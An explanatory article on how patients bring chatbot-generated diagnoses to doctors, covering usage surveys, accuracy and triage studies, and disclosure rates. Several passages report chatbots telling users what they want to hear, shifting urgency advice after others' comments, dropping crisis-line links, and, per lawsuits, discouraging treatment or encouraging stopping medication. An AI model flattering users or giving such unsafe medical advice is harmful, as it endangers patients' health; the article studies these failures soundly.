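# Doctors' review of AI-generated diagnoses that patients bring or forward

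## The routes by which an AI diagnosis reaches a doctor

An AI-generated diagnosis is a named condition, or a ranked list of possible conditions, that software computes from a patient's symptoms, records, images or test results. Doctors also make such ranked lists, which they call differential diagnoses. Anyone with a phone can now get an AI-generated diagnosis from a large language model (LLM), the kind of text-generating AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and many people do so before they see a doctor.

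Some of those answers then reach a doctor. "Forwarding" means passing a result on, whether the patient shows it or the tool sends it. "Clinician review" means that a doctor, nurse practitioner or physician assistant examines the result and decides whether to act on it. Review can be a safeguard because a trained person checks the answer before anyone relies on it, but the answer can also sway that person's judgment. How the answer arrives affects what the reviewer knows and how much time is left to correct a mistake.

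### Three routes

In the simplest route, the patient shows or sends the doctor a chatbot's answer. Tanatarova (2026), in *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare*, quotes a dentist, Andrew Elnazir, whose patients sometimes arrive expecting a lot of dental work because a chatbot has commented on a photo of their teeth. The chatbot may have mistaken a dark stain for a cavity. Elnazir can check by looking in the patient's mouth, but by then the patient has already worried about the diagnosis and the bill.

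Patients also consult a chatbot after seeing the doctor, to check the doctor's opinion. In *Patients are checking physicians against AI, causing frustration*, a Becker's Hospital Review summary of Wall Street Journal reporting from August 2026, Florida internist Jason Goldman describes patients who respond to a recommendation by saying they will ask AI. Others have used chatbot conversations to justify stopping cholesterol medication. Whether the patient consults the chatbot before or after the visit, the doctor sees only what the patient chooses to show, which may be a screenshot of the conclusion without the questions that produced it.

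Some tools send the result to patient and doctor at the same time. For example, a clinic might text its patients a link the day before an appointment. A woman with a cough answers a chatbot's questions, and a list reading "bronchitis, asthma, pneumonia" then appears both on her phone and in the file her doctor will open in the morning. AMIE, a research chatbot from Google, worked roughly this way in one clinic study, where patients used it before their appointments. The doctor doesn't depend on the patient to mention the result, but the patient can still act on it before seeing the doctor.

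A tool can also withhold its diagnosis or plan from the patient until a clinician has reviewed and approved it, an arrangement called sign-off. For example, a man might describe a rash to a telehealth app, which drafts a diagnosis of shingles and a prescription but shows him only that his case is waiting. A doctor reads the draft, corrects it if necessary, and releases it. The patient cannot act on an unchecked diagnosis, but he has to wait, and if the doctor approves a wrong draft, he receives it with a doctor's authority behind it.

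### How many people ask an AI first

The largest published usage figure comes from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Its *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), dated 23 July, reports that more than 300 million people a week bring health-related questions to the chatbot. The figure in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), from January, was over 230 million worldwide. These are the company's own counts, and they include people who want a healthier routine or help preparing for an appointment as well as people who want to know what is wrong with them, so they do not show the number of diagnoses.

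KFF (2026), a US health-policy research organisation, polled 1,343 American adults between 24 February and 2 March and found that 32% had used AI for health information or advice in the past year, with 29% using it for physical health. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) surveyed 3,488 US adults in late June. In that survey, 51% said they use AI chatbots, and half of those users said they use them to figure out what is causing symptoms.

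KFF asked about the past year and reported shares of all adults, while Pew asked chatbot users whether they "ever" do these things. Multiplying Pew's figures by the 51% of adults who use chatbots converts them to shares of all adults, and they then agree closely with KFF's.

| Purpose | Pew: share of chatbot users | Pew: approximate share of all adults | KFF: share of all adults |
|---|---|---|---|
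| Finding the cause of symptoms (KFF: looking up symptoms or general information on conditions) | 50% | 26% | 27% |
| Understanding lab results (KFF: tests, lab results or diagnoses) | 39% | 20% | 19% |
| Deciding whether to see a doctor | 29% | 15% | 16% |

About a quarter of American adults have asked a chatbot a question like "What do I have?", and about a fifth have asked one to interpret a test. KFF found that 41% of those who use AI for health had uploaded personal medical information such as test results or doctors' notes, or 13% of all adults.

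Of the adults who used AI for physical health advice, 58% said they later followed up with a doctor or other provider, though some of them will not have mentioned the chatbot's answer. Younger people followed up less often. Of all adults under 30, 36% had used AI for physical health advice and 21% had used it without following up, so more than half of the young users did not follow up with a provider.

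When a doctor disagrees with a chatbot's answer, the patient who brought it has often already partly accepted it. Among people who had used AI for physical health, 69% trusted such tools at least a fair amount to provide reliable health information, compared with 18% of people who had not.

### What people want from the doctor

People who use a chatbot to look into symptoms do not necessarily want software to decide. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, October 2026), which draws on the same June survey by Pew, reports that 60% of adults were uncomfortable with AI in their own healthcare for tasks like diagnosis and treatment, while 30% were comfortable. In the survey, 37% expected such use to lead to better health, 36% expected worse health, and 26% expected little difference.

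Respondents were more resistant to AI when the stakes were higher. For translation, 78% would accept AI, but 52% wanted a final human review and only 26% would let the AI work alone. About half or more would accept AI analysing scans and explaining lab results with human review. Only 5% would let AI decide insurance claims alone, and Yam and colleagues describe views on AI making diagnoses alone as similarly tepid.

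This preference seems consistent with the usage figures, since many people appear to want to use a chatbot for a first look and have a human decide. But it doesn't show whether the human decides better after seeing the AI's answer.

### What the consumer products do

Until 2026, people who wanted ChatGPT to consider their medical history mostly had to type it in or upload it. Since 23 July 2026, adults in the United States have been able to connect their health data directly. OpenAI lists four sources: Apple Health, which gathers data from phones, watches and other apps; medical records from supported US hospital systems; One Medical, Amazon's chain of primary-care clinics; and Function Health, a lab-testing company. The feature opened on the web and iPhones to both free and paying users, though at launch paying users got a stronger model for health questions.

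Once the data has synced, ChatGPT can use it in any conversation. The January version kept health conversations in a separate space, but early users held more than 70% of them elsewhere, so OpenAI dropped the separation. By default, the user approves each use of the connected data, but can switch to standing permission. When a user asks about tiredness, ChatGPT can now draw on last month's blood count and the user's current prescriptions. OpenAI warns that a medicine may stay on the list after the patient has stopped taking it, and a doctor looking at the answer may not be able to tell that it relied on an outdated list.

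The hospital link brings records into ChatGPT, but the July announcement doesn't describe a way to send ChatGPT's answers back to the treating doctor. One early user talked about making summaries to share with a physical therapist. Most users therefore still have to forward any answers themselves.

Several rivals now offer something similar:

- Microsoft announced Copilot Health on 12 March 2026. Gross, Hames and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing Copilot Health*, describe connections to records from more than 50,000 US hospitals and provider organisations, to over 50 wearable devices and to Function's lab results. It began with a waiting list, and Microsoft has since opened a preview to adults in the US who subscribe to its Microsoft 365 Personal, Family and Premium plans.
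- Amazon first offered its Health AI assistant through One Medical and then extended it to US members of its Prime subscription, according to Tech Edition's *Microsoft launches Copilot Health to help users interpret medical records*.
- Anthropic unveiled Claude for Healthcare in January 2026, as The Next Web's *Microsoft launches Copilot Health* records, and its chatbot Claude can connect to some users' medical records.
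- Epic, whose software many American hospitals use to keep their records, has built an assistant of its own into that software, Becker's Hospital Review notes.

Google's general chatbot, Gemini, also answers health questions. Many people see AI answers without looking for them, because search engines now include AI-written summaries in their results. KFF found that 68% of adults had used a search engine for health information or advice in the past year.

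OpenAI wrote in January that it did not intend ChatGPT Health for diagnosis or treatment, and Microsoft attaches a similar notice to Copilot Health. Both companies present their products as a way to prepare for appointments. Users are less careful about this distinction, as Pew's figure on symptoms shows. If a chatbot names a condition and the patient repeats it to the doctor, the doctor has an AI-generated diagnosis to deal with despite the notice.

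### Better than what?

Whether forwarding makes care safer depends on what would have happened otherwise. The patient might have acted on the AI's answer alone, or might have seen the same doctor, who would have worked without that answer.

Which of these applies depends on the patient. In KFF's poll, 18% of people who used AI for health said a major reason was that they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment, and 19% said a major reason was that they could not afford one. For them, the realistic alternative to a reviewed AI answer is often an unreviewed one, which can be dangerous. Tanatarova reports a lawsuit filed in July 2026 by a Florida man who alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment and that he nearly died of a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. But 41% of users said a major reason was that they wanted to look things up before deciding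 whether to see a provider, and many of them would have gone anyway. For those patients, the fair comparison is with the doctor working alone.

Forwarding can do better on one comparison and worse on the other. An AI suggestion can change a doctor's answer in two ways. In a rescue, a correct suggestion moves the doctor from a wrong diagnosis to the right one. In a harmful switch, a wrong suggestion moves the doctor from the right diagnosis to a wrong one. For example, a man with a sore, swollen calf has a blood clot in a deep vein. It is a rescue if the doctor first thinks of a muscle strain, but an AI suggestion of a clot leads to a scan that finds it. It is a harmful switch if the doctor first suspects a clot, but sends the man home after reading an AI suggestion of a strain.

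Now take 100 patients, with invented numbers. The doctor working alone gets 70 right and the AI working alone gets 60. Both are right about 45 of the patients, only the doctor about 25 and only the AI about 15. The remaining 15 are shared errors, cases that each gets wrong when working alone. Suppose the doctor then sees the AI's answer for every patient. In 6 of the 15 cases where only the AI was right, the doctor is persuaded. In 10 of the 25 where only the doctor was right, the doctor gives way. If nothing else changes, the total is

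correct with the AI's answer = correct alone + rescues − harmful switches = 70 + 6 − 10 = 66.

Sixty-six correct diagnoses is more than the 60 the AI would have made alone, but fewer than the 70 the doctor would have made without it. Someone who cares about people with no access to a doctor could call this arrangement a success, while someone running a clinic could reasonably refuse it based on the same results. With 10 rescues and 6 harmful switches, forwarding would lead to 74 correct diagnoses, more than either the AI or the doctor would make alone.

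Two habits of mind explain much of why a doctor might accept a wrong suggestion. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it, or to miss what the machine does not mention. A doctor examining the swollen calf might accept "muscle strain" even though the leg is warm and the man has just spent eleven hours on a plane. The doctor might also never think of a clot because the AI's list left it out. This second error is harder to notice because there is no wrong statement to object to.

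Anchoring means sticking too closely to the first diagnosis one hears or thinks of. A referral letter, a worried spouse or the doctor's own first impression can cause it. A patient who opens the visit by reading out a chatbot's conclusion can trigger both anchoring and deference to machines, because the suggestion comes first and comes from a machine. Anchoring can also work against the AI. A doctor who settled on a strain before looking at the screen may dismiss a correct warning about a clot.

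## What the AI tells the patient, and how often it is wrong

Suppose a man with type 1 diabetes tells a chatbot that he is very thirsty, keeps urinating and feels sick. A typical answer names a likely diagnosis, here diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), and recommends how soon to get help. The advice is often conditional. For example, it may tell him to check his blood sugar and ketones now, see someone today, and go to the emergency department if the readings are high or he can't take them. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) collected 720 such answers from six models. In 60% of them, the advice to seek more urgent care depended on information the model didn't yet have, and 37% included at least one question for the patient.

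The AI can name the right condition but give the wrong advice on urgency, so the doctor has to check both. A patient who mentions only the diagnosis leaves out the advice that determines whether he goes to hospital that night.

The model's stated confidence is little help in spotting its errors. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) tested chatbots on 112 written psychiatric cases. When the chatbots rated their confidence, they rated it as high in 95.6% of answers, including all 23 in which they judged an emergency to be less urgent than it was.

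The error rate depends heavily on who describes the case. A model names the condition correctly far more often when it reads a complete write-up than when it talks with a member of the public. Advice on urgency needs separate testing, because a model can identify the disease and still send the patient to the wrong place for care.

### When the model reads a complete written case

Researchers have tested diagnostic software on difficult written cases since 1959, when Ledley and Lusted proposed the method in *Science*. Early programs followed hand-written rules or calculated probabilities. Online symptom checkers later offered the public a similar service, asking set questions and returning a list of conditions. In *Evaluation of symptom checkers for self diagnosis and triage* (2015), Semigran, Linder and colleagues tested 23 of these checkers on 45 written cases. The checkers listed the correct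 diagnosis first in 34% of the tests and in the top 20 in 58%, and they gave appropriate advice on urgency in 57%.

LLMs do much better on this kind of test. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1, which work through a problem at length before answering. The figures here come from the 2024 preprint, which covers 79 emergency patients rather than the 76 in the version Science published on 30 April 2026.

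The researchers first gave o1-preview 143 real patients' cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, chosen because they are hard. Arjun Manrai, a senior author, called them full of "arcane or distracting matter" in Harvard Magazine's *AI Outperforms Doctors in Emergency Room Tasks, New Harvard Study Shows*. The model's differential diagnosis included the correct condition in 78.3% of cases but listed it first in only 52%, so a patient who remembered only the first diagnosis would have had the wrong one nearly half the time.

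The model might have seen some of these cases in training, so Brodeur and colleagues compared its scores on cases from before and after its training data ended. It scored 79.8% on the earlier cases and 73.5% on the later ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The emergency patients are more relevant to ordinary care. The team took the records of randomly selected patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and cut each record off at three points in the visit. At each point, o1 and two senior doctors each wrote a differential diagnosis from the record. Two other doctors scored the lists without knowing whether o1 or a doctor had written them, and for more than 80% of the lists they said they couldn't tell. The table gives the share of patients for whom o1 and each senior doctor found the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

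| Point in the visit | o1 | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| Examination by the emergency doctor | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

When patients arrived, o1 was right about nine more of them than the better of the two doctors. By admission, its lead had shrunk to three. Its lead was largest when the record contained the least information, which is encouraging for a tool that patients use early on.

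But hospital staff had written that record, and Smithsonian Magazine notes that the model worked from written documentation alone. Neither o1 nor the two doctors it was compared with had to get the history from the patient, as doctors normally would. Even with the history already written down, o1 missed about a third of the diagnoses on arrival and a fifth at admission. Brodeur and colleagues point out that emergency doctors often care less about naming the disease than about what to do immediately and where to send the patient. OpenAI has since followed o1 with the GPT-5 series and then GPT-6.2, which it introduced in November 2026.

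Microsoft's MAI-DxO study is closer to a consultation, because the system has to ask for information. The preprint, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), describes a second language model, called the Gatekeeper, that holds the full case file and reveals findings only on request. MAI-DxO is a layer of software on top of an existing LLM, and the best-known 2025 results used OpenAI's o3. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) explains that the software has the model act as a panel of clinical experts. The panel decides what to ask, orders tests, and revises its working diagnosis as results come in.

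The peer-reviewed version appeared in Science on 22 October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 complex cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. Doctors scored 22% unaided and 36% with textbooks and online references. On a separate set of more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

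The AI's lead over doctors is smaller than Microsoft first advertised. King and Nori (2025), in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, announced a score of up to 85%, more than four times the doctors' rate. The ratio falls to about 2.3 when the doctors can look things up, as they would at work. The comparison is also with individual generalists, whereas a hospital would usually pass such cases to specialists or a team.

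The software accounts for only part of the accuracy. In the preprint it added an average of 11 percentage points to the accuracy of the underlying models, and Begeek's *DxO* (2026) reports that results still depend heavily on the choice of model and that the gains are limited in emergency cases. Newer models can replace o3, so the 83% may already be out of date. The Gatekeeper is a bigger reason for caution, because it gives MAI-DxO accurate answers from a case file. A real patient asked about a rash might say "no" because it is on his back, where he can't see it. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess in which real patients will talk to the system and researchers will compare its assessments with doctors'.

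### When an ordinary person does the asking

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, Nature Medicine, 2026) reports a randomized trial from Oxford that tested what happens when members of the public describe the symptoms. Each of the 1,298 participants, all adults in the UK, played a patient at home. A participant might read that he was a 20-year-old student with a sudden, severe headache. He then had to name the conditions he was considering and choose a next step on a five-point scale, from looking after himself to calling an ambulance.

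Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the right next step for each. Four other doctors, who hadn't seen those answers, listed the conditions that could plausibly explain the symptoms. Naming any one condition on the combined list counted as correct.

Participants were randomly assigned to four groups. Three groups each used a different LLM, either OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the UK's National Health Service website. Each group produced 600 answers.

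The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, which named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right next step in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right next step in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right next step about as often as the people using the models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

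The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, depending on the model, so about a quarter of the correct answers they could have given never came up. Participants then left roughly half of the correct answers they did receive out of their final answers.

To find out why, Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and more symptoms came out later in only seven of those 16. One participant given the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Doctors are trained to ask for such details because patients may not know they matter.

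The second loss came when participants chose among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. The conditions in participants' final answers were correct 38.7% of the time, so participants were barely able to tell correct suggestions from incorrect ones.

The whole conversation is therefore more useful to a doctor than the patient's summary of it. In this trial, the conversation contained a relevant condition about twice as often as the participant's conclusion did, though it also contained a larger number of wrong conditions.

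The trial was limited because its participants weren't ill and could report only what the script told them, while a real patient can press on his own stomach and say where it hurts. The models also date from 2024, and OpenAI (GPT-6.2), Meta (Muse) and Cohere have since released newer ones. Newer chatbots may ask better questions, and some tools, such as Google's AMIE, conduct the interview themselves.

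But better exam results alone wouldn't show that the problem has gone. Bean and colleagues compared how well people did using each model with the model's own scores on licensing-exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%. They then replaced the human participants with LLMs playing patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real people did, and their scores didn't predict which scenarios people would find hard.

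### How the model judges urgency

Advice on urgency can do harm before any doctor sees it, because a patient who reads "see someone this week" may stay at home. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's consumer product two days after its January launch, when it ran on the gpt-5-mini model.

The team wrote 30 scenarios from 21 areas of medicine, each in two versions. One gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as blood test or examination results. They varied the patient's race and sex, any obstacles to getting care, and whether a friend or relative had commented on the symptoms. The 60 cases, in 16 variants each, produced 960 answers. In each answer, ChatGPT Health had to pick one of four recommendations: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48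 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

When three doctors had agreed on the correct urgency level, the product was most accurate in the middle of the scale. It was right for 93% of the cases that could wait weeks and 77% of those that needed a doctor within two days. It told 65% of the patients who could have stayed at home to see a doctor, but sent none of them to an emergency department. It rated 52% of the emergencies as less urgent than they were.

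That last figure made headlines, but it comes from only four written cases covering two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis. ChatGPT Health got 33 of 64 answers wrong, and 28 of those errors were on asthma. Ramaswamy and colleagues separately tested stroke, meningitis, a severe allergic reaction and a tear in the body's main artery, and ChatGPT Health got the urgency right in all 128 answers. The figure therefore doesn't mean that the product misses half of all emergencies. In the two conditions where it made errors, the danger lies in how the illness is developing.

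In its explanation of the asthma case with test results, ChatGPT Health correctly described slightly raised carbon dioxide as an early sign that the man wasn't breathing well enough. It then discounted the sign, partly because he was "still speaking in full sentences". A doctor who read the whole explanation, rather than just the recommendation, would have had a good chance of catching the error because the explanation included the warning sign.

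Pulse reported that OpenAI welcomed independent research but objected that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. To test part of that objection, Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran the same 60 cases, without the 16 variations, through six newer models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also changed how the case was worded and how the model had to answer. The under-triage rate for the four emergency cases changed a great deal.

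| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters, with an explanation | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One of four letters | 21% |

Free text is closest to normal use, and it scored worst. But all the free-text errors fell in the "24 to 48 hours" category, and the advice was usually more urgent than that label suggests. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models told the patient to check his readings, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high. The four-point scale has no category for advice to be seen that day, or sooner under certain conditions. A doctor who reviewed two of these answers judged both appropriate and safe.

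Doctors disagree about the asthma case. Ramaswamy and colleagues write that no experienced clinician would delay care for the patients who were under-triaged in their test. The doctor working with Fraile Navarro did not think the emergency department was the only defensible answer for a man who can speak in full sentences after four doses of his inhaler. When the researchers gave only his symptoms, most AI answers recommended less urgent care than the emergency department, however the researchers asked.

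The retest makes the 52% figure a less reliable measure of how often chatbots miss emergencies. It doesn't rule out a problem with ChatGPT Health, which the researchers couldn't test because it wasn't available in Australia. It also doesn't show that conditional advice works. Advice such as "Go if your ketones are high" protects only patients who can and do measure their ketones. OpenAI relaunched ChatGPT Health in July 2026, and no retest of the new version seems to have appeared. Newer models have also replaced the six retested ones as their makers' top models.

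A test of somewhat later models on questions about breathing problems found lower error rates. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports under-triage in 4.7% of answers from ChatGPT-5.5, 9.3% from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 13.3% from Grok 4.1, based on 150 answers each. In the 50 high-risk answers from each model, where errors are most dangerous, the rates were 8%, 16% and 22%. The test used different questions from the ChatGPT Health study, so it can't show how much the models improved, but it does show that the choice of chatbot matters. OpenAI and Google have since released GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4.

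### How the patient's wording changes the answer

Two participants in the Oxford trial got the same scenario, in which a student suddenly develops a severe headache at the cinema. The scenario describes a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a potentially fatal bleed around the brain. Both participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room.

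Some invented numbers show why one word can matter so much. Take 200 people with a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, and suppose that 10 of them have a bleed. Suppose also that the headache came on suddenly in 9 of those 10, but in only 19 of the other 190. Among the 28 people with a sudden headache, the chance of a bleed is

9 ÷ (9 + 19) ≈ 32%.

Among the 172 patients whose headache built up gradually, the chance is 1 in 172, or about 0.6%. For someone who hasn't said how it started, the chance is 10 in 200, or 5%. A model should therefore prompt the patient to say how the headache started, because assuming that it wasn't sudden makes the risk look about one-eighth of what it is.

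The pair of conversations doesn't prove that the missing word caused the bad advice, because LLMs can give different answers to the same message. Bean and colleagues present the pair as an example of inconsistency. Still, if the second participant had been a real patient and had forwarded the answer, the doctor would have read advice that suits a migraine, with no sign that a crucial fact was missing. Asking the patient "How quickly did it start?" would have recovered that fact.

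Patients can also influence the answer by how they phrase the question. Bean and colleagues noticed that several participants mainly asked closed questions, such as whether the symptoms could be related to stress. A chatbot can accurately say yes, since stress does cause headaches, without mentioning that a bleed can too. The patient may then tell the doctor that "the AI said it was stress," although the patient suggested it first.

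Chatbots also tend to agree with their users. Developers train them partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often prefer answers that support what they already think. How much this distorts diagnoses is uncertain. The closest evidence is from the ChatGPT Health test, which included comments from friends and relatives, such as "My friend said it's nothing serious". In cases where doctors had accepted either of two neighbouring levels of urgency, adding a comment raised the share of answers that changed level from 3.3% to 13.3%. Comments had no significant effect in cases with one correct level. Nearly all the changed answers stayed within the range the doctors accepted, and only slightly more than half of the changes were towards less urgent care. Because the comments came from other people and some were false alarms, the experiment measured how easily such comments change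 the chatbot's answers more than its tendency to agree with the patient.

Adding information can also make the answer worse. One case in the same test was a 27-year-old with suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT Health displayed a link to a crisis line in all 16 variants when the message contained only symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 when the researchers added normal blood test results, which have no bearing on the danger. A patient who uploads all his test results could therefore get a less safe answer.

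## Which results reach the doctor and get read

A doctor can correct a chatbot's mistake only if the patient seeks care and shares the answer, and the doctor reads it. Some answers are lost at each step. Those that reach the doctor include false alarms, which take up time and lead to tests.

### Patients who never seek care

In late 2025, the polling company Gallup and West Health, a group of nonprofit health organisations, surveyed more than 5,500 US adults. According to West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)*, they asked 2,407 recent users of AI for health whether its advice had kept them, in the past 30 days, from seeing a provider they "otherwise would have seen". Raynes and Maese, in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, report that 14% said yes. They estimate the national total at about 14 million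 adults, although 14% of the quarter of adults who have used AI for health would be closer to 9 million.

Skipping a visit can be the right choice, since a person with a cold often doesn't need a doctor. The survey didn't check what was wrong with people, so it can't show how many skipped visits were needed. People didn't need to trust the AI much to act on its information. Only 4% of recent users strongly trusted the accuracy of its health information, and 11% said it had given them advice they believed was unsafe.

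Chatbots can also affect whether and when people contact a doctor. *Generative AI use before medical visits* (Wójcik, Rulkiewicz and Domienik-Karłowicz, 2026) surveyed 1,044 Polish adults in March and April 2026, 519 of whom had used AI before a medical visit. Of these, 35.5% said the AI's information had sped up their decision to contact a doctor, 18.7% said it had delayed the decision, and 14.3% said they had decided not to go. The rest reported no influence. About as many people therefore said AI had delayed or prevented contact as said it had sped it up. In answer to another question, 27.7% said they had at some point given up a visit because the AI suggested they didn't need one. The researchers recruited mainly through Instagram, so the sample was younger and more interested in AI than Poland as a whole.

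People don't always follow even clear advice to seek care. *Patient Perspectives on the Usefulness of an Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Symptom Checker* (Meyer, Giardina and colleagues, 2020) reports a 2018 survey of people who had used Isabel, an online symptom checker. Only 14 of the 26 people told to go to the emergency department went.

In the Polish survey, 377 of the 880 people who had used AI for health had changed their health behaviour without seeing a doctor first. Most of the changes were to diet, supplements or over-the-counter medicines, but 56 people had stopped taking a medicine. Tanatarova mentions a lawsuit filed in October 2026 by the family of a Seattle woman with epilepsy who died after tapering off her medication. The family alleges that ChatGPT gave her dangerous and inaccurate advice.

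Forwarding AI diagnoses to doctors is least likely to correct false reassurance, because a patient who is wrongly told they are fine sees no need to contact a doctor, whereas a patient who gets a false alarm goes to a doctor, who can rule it out.

Some invented numbers show how this can mislead doctors about the chatbot too. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot about chest pain, and 50 of them need urgent care. The chatbot wrongly reassures 10 of the 50 and wrongly alarms 100 of the other 950. If 80 of the alarmed people see a doctor but only 2 of the reassured people do, then doctors see

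80 of 100 false alarms, but only 2 of 10 false reassurances.

False alarms outnumber false reassurances by 10 to 1, but among the patients who come in, the ratio is 40 to 1. A doctor judging by those patients would therefore think false reassurances are rarer than they are. The eight falsely reassured people whom doctors never saw are in the most danger. Some of them will come in later, when a doctor can still diagnose them, but they will be sicker and will have lost time.

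This also makes such errors hard for researchers to count in daily life. In *Evaluation of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy and Usability of a Symptom Checker*, Fraser, Cohan and colleagues (2022) could identify unsafe advice from the Ada symptom checker because the patients were already in an emergency department. Of 37 recommendations, 5 were judged unsafe by at least two doctors.

### Patients who don't mention the AI

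Meyer and colleagues' survey is the earliest good measure of how many patients tell their doctors about AI-generated diagnoses. They emailed 4,000 registered US users of Isabel, which takes symptoms in everyday language and returns a ranked list of conditions. Of the 213 respondents who saw a doctor after using it, 103 (48%) discussed the findings. Many who did not mention them expected the doctor to disapprove, or to feel mistrusted or second-guessed.

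Of the patients who did raise their results, about 60% felt that their doctor was open to discussing them, and 20% felt the opposite. Patients who had previously had a wrong or missed diagnosis arguably had the best reason to want a second check, and they raised their results about as often as other patients did. But only 32% of them felt that the doctor was interested, compared with 59% of the others.

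More recent surveys give very different rates, partly because their questions differ. Zocdoc, a doctor-booking website, commissioned a survey of 1,186 US adults and 1,000 healthcare providers in February 2026. Zocdoc's *The Health Secret 1 in 5 Patients Keep From Their Doctors* reports that more than one in five patients had hidden their AI use from their doctor. Patients who never thought to mention it might not call that hiding, so the share who didn't tell their doctor is probably higher.

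Wójcik and colleagues asked 519 people who had used AI before a visit whether they had told their doctor, and 82.5% answered no and 11.9% yes. The survey didn't confirm that the visit took place, so some of those who answered no may not have seen a doctor. Still, the share answering no was almost the same, 82.7%, among people who said AI had never led them to give up a visit.

Most participants in a Saudi survey, *Assessing the Use, Impact, and Perspectives of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, also said they did not tell their doctors about their AI use. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, a nationally representative survey, estimates that about 8 million young Americans have asked a chatbot for mental health advice and about 5 million of them told nobody.

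These rates give a rough estimate of how many AI answers reach a doctor. In KFF's poll, 58 of every 100 people who used AI for physical health advice later followed up with a provider. If 48% of those mentioned the AI, as the Isabel users did, doctors would hear about it from roughly 28 of the 100. At the Polish rate of 12%, they would hear about it from roughly 7. The surveys covered different countries and tools, so neither estimate is precise, but under either one, most answers never reach a doctor.

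Fear of the doctor's reaction is the main reason patients stay silent. In the Polish survey, 88% of those who hadn't told a doctor cited this fear, and 73% didn't want to undermine the doctor's authority. Fear of judgment was also the leading reason in Zocdoc's survey, at 39%, according to HIT Consultant (2026). Embarrassment about the subject may also contribute. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) found that 18% of US adults use chatbots for health information they are uncomfortable talking about.

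The fear seems partly mistaken. In Zocdoc's survey, 77% of providers felt positive about patients using AI for health, and 60% would rather patients consulted AI than Google. HIT Consultant reports that 72% of providers said they could tell when a patient had used AI, but they may overestimate this because they rarely find out when they were wrong.

Patients seem more likely to tell doctors they have used AI when asked. Emily Kirkpatrick, an Australian doctor quoted in InSight+'s *When your patient arrives with an AI self-diagnosis* (2026), can remember only one patient who volunteered the information. That patient had uploaded photos of a skin lesion to ChatGPT, which correctly advised a visit to the GP and a referral for a biopsy. But patients are usually open about it when Kirkpatrick asks. In the Polish survey, 30% of those who had stayed silent said the doctor hadn't asked.

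A chatbot's answer can shape a visit even if nobody mentions it. Two-thirds of the Polish AI users to whom the question applied had asked for extra tests, a second opinion or both. A doctor might hear a request for a brain scan without learning that a chatbot had listed a tumour, and so not explain why a tumour is unlikely. The patient may leave still believing the chatbot. If the chatbot was right, the doctor has missed information that could have led to the correct diagnosis. How often either happens is unknown. *The Parallel Consultation*, an August 2026 review of psychiatric care, concludes that low disclosure is well documented but that its effect on diagnostic accuracy remains a hypothesis.

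### Results that arrive but go unread

There is less evidence about whether doctors read the results, because surveys rely on clinicians' accounts of what they usually do, not records of what they opened. In Wolters Kluwer's *Patients are using AI to drive more engaged conversations with their doctors*, 42% of patients said they frequently or very frequently brought AI-generated information to appointments, and 59% said the doctor or nurse welcomed it and engaged with it. Among clinicians, 43% reported frequently reviewing and using such information. These figures may be optimistic, since Wolters Kluwer sells reference software to clinicians and people tend to overstate how carefully they read.

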